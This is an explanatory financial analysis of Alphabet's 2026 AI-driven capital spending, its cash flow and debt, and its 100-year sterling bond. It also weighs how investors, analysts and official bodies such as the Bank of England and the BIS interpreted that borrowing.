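Alphabet's third-quarter revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.6 billion, operating income rose 30%, and Google Cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. But capital expenditure rose 114% and took up 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier.

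Timing made the third quarter look worse. Cash from operations fell by 13% even though operating income rose, mainly because Alphabet had more money tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items. These absorbed $17.4 billion, whereas a year earlier they had released $3.8 billion. Without this $21.2 billion swing, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $12 billion.

Some of the swing should reverse when customers pay. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. That increase may last longer, because Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems built around its own AI chips and needs to hold stock.

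Free cash flow is likely to be negative in the fourth quarter too. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion that quarter to reach its capital spending target for the year. If operations bring in $52.4 billion, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, free cash flow will be between about −$11 billion and −$21 billion.

In the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, and it bought back no shares. Almost all of the note money came from the August dollar sale and the Australian sale. Rijo's figures don't show whether the $12.4 billion is in addition to June's $84.8 billion or is partly late payment for the same offerings.

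Alphabet's long-term debt was $46.5 billion at the end of 2025. By late October 2026 it had sold another $80.8 billion of bonds in all currencies, which would bring the total to about $127 billion, before any repayments or changes in exchange rates. November's euro bonds would add about $7 billion. On that estimate, Alphabet's debt has nearly tripled in less than a year, and the century bond makes up about 1% of it.

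Alphabet's spending commitments are much larger than its debts. Its quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These don't count as debt in the accounts because a company generally records a liability only once the supplier has delivered. But they limit how quickly Alphabet could cut spending to protect its lenders.

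Over nine months, Alphabet raised more than $165 billion from lenders and new shareholders, far more than it needed to cover its cash flow shortfall of $4.8 billion before dividends and acquisitions. It spent about $37 billion of that on buying Wiz and Intersect, and is presumably holding much of the rest for future spending.

Alphabet may not wait long before borrowing again. Cash from operations grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about $210 billion in 2027. Capital expenditure of $300 billion would then leave Alphabet about $90 billion short that year, before dividends.

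## What have investors and analysts read into the sale?

Commentators drew four conclusions from the century bond. Some thought it showed that lenders expect Alphabet to outlast the AI build-out. Others thought lenders were relying on its advertising and cloud income, whatever happened to AI. A third group thought buyers simply wanted long sterling assets. The most pessimistic saw it as a sign that the market was near its peak. Several people held more than one of these views, and some of the evidence fits all of them.

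### Outlasting the AI build-out

The Bloomberg columnist Marcus Ashworth, among the most confident commentators, called Alphabet "a vanishingly rare beast amid the herd of indebted sovereigns" in Advisor Perspectives and suggested that its bonds could help investors diversify away from government debt. Bruno Schneller, managing partner at Erlen Capital Management, told Global Finance that few other companies could credibly borrow for so long.

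The best evidence for this view is that lenders accepted only 16 basis points more on the century bond than on Alphabet's 2058 bond. GlobalCapital was more doubtful, pointing out that the consultancy EY puts the average lifespan of an S&P 500 company at 15 years. That figure is less alarming for lenders than it looks, because when a company disappears in a merger, the buyer usually takes on its debts.

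Lenders also didn't need to be confident that Alphabet would repay them in 2126. The first 20 years of interest made up about 70% of the bond's present value, so the price mainly shows that they expected Alphabet to keep paying into the 2040s. That is still longer than three successive generations of servers would last, at six years each.

### Relying on advertising and cloud income

John Atkins, who edits US bond coverage at the data firm PitchBook, said in Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree to fund AI* (2026) that Alphabet had paid "very, very skinny spreads" in the previous day's dollar sale. He said investors saw the company as a safe bet.

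The idea that lenders had no opinion about AI is an inference from how little extra yield they wanted and how easily Alphabet's existing business, mostly advertising, could pay them. Atkins didn't claim this. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) supports the inference. It attributes the easy sale of hyperscalers' bonds to strong demand for debt from these companies, most of which have low debt ratios and ratings of AA- or above.

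Alphabet's spread widened in July, around the time it raised its spending plan. TMTPost reported that Michael Teig, a credit strategist at UniCredit, wrote that wider spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had reopened the debate about whether the companies' business model was viable. A lender with no view on AI might also have wanted a higher yield, because extra borrowing weakens any company. But Teig's comment suggests that some investors were judging the AI investment itself.

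Cloud income is also hard to separate from AI. The Bank of England describes "circular" arrangements in which technology companies invest in AI companies that then buy their products. If those customers ran short of money, a hyperscaler could lose cloud revenue just as the value of its investments fell. Advertising income is more likely to be independent of the AI boom, although AI could reduce it by drawing people away from search.

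### Supplying long sterling bonds

Some British fund managers thought the sale revealed more about the sterling market than about AI. Nick Hayes told City AM that it was further evidence of sterling's place as the "go-to asset class for long-dated credit". Greg Venizelos of St James's Place called demand "solid rather than exceptional" and thought the bond would suit insurers and pension funds. Similarly, Ashworth suspected that reinsurers had asked for the bond.

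The order book supports this explanation, because the century bond drew about twice as many orders relative to its size as the other four sterling tranches. The borrower, the currency and the day were the same, so confidence in Alphabet can't explain the difference. Either investors particularly wanted the longest bond, or they inflated their orders for it more than their orders for the others.

A shortage of long sterling bonds can't explain the whole sale, though. Alphabet's dollar bonds had drawn heavy demand the day before, in a market with different buyers. The shortage is also easy to exaggerate. According to the Bank of England's July report, investors' preferences in the gilt market have shifted "notably shorter". If demand for 100-year company debt was strong, other hyperscalers had a good reason to issue it, yet none appears to have done so.

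### A sign of the top?

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 financial crisis, compared Alphabet with Motorola, which sold a 100-year bond in 1997. In a post quoted on Slashdot, he called 1997 "the last year Motorola was considered a big deal". Burry had bet against Nvidia and the software company Palantir, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Compares Alphabet's 100-Year Bonds to Motorola's Downfall*, so he stood to gain if investors lost faith in AI.

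Bill Blain of Wind Shift Capital told CNBC that the bond looked "a bit like a signal of a top", according to a post on Binance. He described the scale of AI borrowing as unprecedented. An unnamed fund manager made a similar argument to MarketWatch.

Motorola's decline is a better warning for Alphabet's shareholders than for its lenders, because Motorola has kept paying interest on its century bond. Motorola is also a single example, chosen after its decline was known. Coca-Cola sold a century bond in the same decade and is still a leading company.

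GlobalCapital made a broader case, citing the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia as one example. The state sold four 100-year bonds, the last in 2022, the year interest rates rose sharply and the state's industry lost its cheap Russian energy. But GlobalCapital also noted that many earlier century bonds appeared when rates were low, while Alphabet sold its bond as rates were coming down from a recent peak.

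Richard Carter, head of fixed income research at Quilter Cheviot, told City AM that the bond "definitely plays into" the story of very high AI borrowing, but he saw very little sign that investors in highly rated company bonds were struggling to absorb the debt.

Share prices since February haven't settled the argument. By April, global shares had fallen 8% from their February level, after war broke out in the Middle East. They then recovered, and by late June an index of American semiconductor companies had gained 97% since the start of the year, according to the Bank of England. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value and then regained part of it. Anyone who sold chip shares because of the century bond would have missed a large rise, but one good half-year can't disprove a prediction that gave no date.

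There is better support for the pessimists in the bond market, where the century bond's price fell by about a tenth in five months. But most of that fall came from higher gilt yields, and the bond's sale could hardly have been a sign of a coming war with Iran.

### What does a lender gain if AI succeeds?

Ashworth thought lenders should welcome growth plans that promised returns far above Alphabet's interest costs. Those returns mostly belong to shareholders, since Alphabet owes its century bondholders the same fixed interest and principal however profitable AI turns out to be. Success helps bondholders only by making those payments safer, which can raise the bond's resale price.

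The table compares £100 invested in Alphabet's shares with £100 of principal of the century bond, bought at the issue price of £99.73, over ten years. It leaves out dividends and any return from reinvesting interest. The changes in the share price are invented for illustration.

| Outcome after ten years | Value of the shares | Value of the bond | Bond plus £61 of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays off | £300 | £107 | £168 |
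| AI disappoints | £50 | £86 | £147 |
| AI displaces Google's search business and Alphabet defaults | £0 | £40 | £101 |

In the first row, the bond's yield falls by 0.4 percentage points because lenders consider Alphabet safer. In the second, it rises by one percentage point. In the third, Alphabet defaults just after the tenth interest payment and lenders recover 40% of the principal. Gilt yields stay the same in all three.

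The shareholder's result ranges from tripling the money to losing all of it. The lender earns about 6.7% a year in the best case and roughly breaks even in the worst, though an earlier default or a lower recovery would mean a loss. Even if investors came to consider Alphabet as safe as the British government, the bond would be worth only about £124 after ten years, a return of 7.9% a year. Displacement might also cost Alphabet much of its search income without causing a default, in which case the lender's result would be closer to the second row.

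Lenders and shareholders can therefore disagree about how much risk the company should take. For example, a company worth £200 million that owes £100 million might have a choice between carrying on as it is and putting everything into a project that is equally likely to leave it worth £360 million or £40 million.

| | Company's value | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | £200 million | £100 million | £100 million |
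| Project succeeds | £360 million | £100 million | £260 million |
| Project fails | £40 million | £40 million | £0 |
| Average of the two project outcomes | £200 million | £70 million | £130 million |

The project creates no value on average, but it moves £30 million from lenders to shareholders. Lenders try to prevent this with covenants or charge for it through a higher yield. Alphabet's bondholders have almost no covenants, so they depend on the yield and the company's financial cushion.

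That cushion is still very large. Investors valued Alphabet's shares at almost $4 trillion in February, and its debt had reached roughly $134 billion by early November. If the shares lost 90% of their February value, they would still be worth about three times the debt. With default that remote, shareholders bear most of the risk of the AI gamble, although Alphabet's spending commitments of more than $1 trillion could use up the cushion faster than a comparison with its debt alone would show.

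The same difference in payoffs helps to interpret a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Its January paper, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees's *Financing the AI boom* (2026), found that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing. Shares should rise more than bonds on good news even when shareholders and lenders have the same expectations, because only shareholders receive the extra profit. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that lenders were more sceptical about AI.

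### Do lenders distinguish between AI spenders?

Lenders betting on AI in general would have little reason to treat one hyperscaler very differently from another, whereas lenders who cared mainly about each company's ability to repay would demand wider spreads from the weaker ones.

Credit default swaps are one way to check. A swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. At 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. These contracts usually run for about five years, and their prices don't depend on British insurers' demand for long sterling bonds.

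The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that swap prices for hyperscalers had risen by March 2026, especially for those with lower credit ratings. It attributes the rise to the amount of borrowing and to uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off. Lenders were therefore distinguishing between companies, which supports the view that they looked first at existing income and debt. The paper gives no prices for individual companies, so it doesn't show how large Alphabet's advantage was.

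Axios reported in February that Oracle's bonds were less popular than those of Meta or Alphabet because investors had more concerns about Oracle's prospects. Yet Oracle had just drawn slightly more orders per dollar of bonds on sale than Alphabet. This is possible because investors place orders at the yield on offer, so a weaker borrower can attract plenty of them by paying more. Spreads are therefore a better measure of investors' trust than order books.

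S&P also rates Alphabet above Meta, and Oracle far below both. Ratings affect how much of a company's debt many investors can buy and what yield they ask for. Amazon's weaker sterling order book in September is harder to interpret because the market had changed since February.

The spread on Alphabet's long dollar bonds also widened between February and August, despite its strong credit rating. Lenders seem to distinguish strong AI spenders from weak ones but demand higher spreads from all of them when spending grows. This is consistent with lenders trusting Alphabet's finances, but it is evidence against the idea that they took no view on AI.

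GlobalCapital noted that demand for bonds had pushed spreads across the market in February to record lows or to levels last seen before the 2008 financial crisis. Alphabet's cheap borrowing could reflect trust in the company, but it also fits the argument that lenders in general had become too relaxed.

### Official warnings about AI debt

Official bodies became more worried as the year went on. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees wrote that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". By June, according to Fortune (2026), the BIS was comparing the boom with earlier ones that had ended in recessions. It expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026, and warned that this spending was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow.

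In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that inflation could make money harder to raise and strain AI borrowers, The New Arab reported. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) lists hyperscalers' spending among the forces behind the rise in share prices before the war.

The Bank of England, which has published the most detailed figures, reported that hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt at the end of 2025 but more than 15% of new issues in 2026 up to early May. It said investors had "easily absorbed" the new bonds, and by July it saw little evidence that this borrowing was squeezing out other borrowers. That supports the more optimistic interpretations of Alphabet's sale, at least for the first half of the year.

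By November the Bank expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond sales, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The 8% is lower than the July figure because it covers the whole year and every currency. Alphabet had sold about $88 billion of bonds by early November, so it may account for more than a quarter of the 2026 total. Even so, hyperscalers were borrowing less than some people had expected; in February, Atkins had thought their bond sales could reach half a trillion dollars.

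Companies other than the five hyperscalers do much of the borrowing for AI. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related debt issued by mid-2026, of which the hyperscalers accounted for nearly 40%, according to The Global Treasurer's *What the $489B AI Debt Wave Means for Treasury Risk* (2026). In a forecast cited by the Bank of England, Morgan Stanley expects data centres to need about $3.2 trillion in outside funding from 2026 to 2028, with only $650 billion coming from investment-grade bonds such as Alphabet's. It expects another $700 billion to come from private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public markets.

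Some of this debt doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. In a typical arrangement described by the BIS, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre. The hyperscaler owns a minority stake and promises to rent the building for years, and its rent pays the lenders. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has taken on something very similar to a debt.

The Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' combined debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), that figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, so it measures what they might have to pay, and most of it isn't ordinary debt. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque"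 and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

These warnings give some support to the view that the century bond was a sign of excess, but none of them identifies a market peak or predicts that Alphabet will default. In its July report, the Bank tested the effects of a sharp loss of faith in AI. In its scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, company bond spreads widen by 350 basis points, and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of that fall caused by the wider spreads. The Bank concluded that British banks could withstand such a shock.

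Holders of the century bond would fare worse. If its spread widened by 350 basis points from its level at the sale and gilt yields didn't change, its price would fall from £99.73 to about £63, a loss of 37%. Alphabet's high rating should limit how much the spread widens, and gilt yields might fall in a recession. But a crisis that began with AI could hurt Alphabet more than other companies with similar ratings.

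Bondholders could also lose money in a boom. The Bank said in November that AI investment might be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world. If AI paid off and gilt yields rose by one percentage point, the century bond in the earlier example would be worth about £91 after ten years instead of £107, even with the narrower spread. An owner who sold then would take a loss on the price even though Alphabet had done well from AI, but would have earned interest in the meantime.
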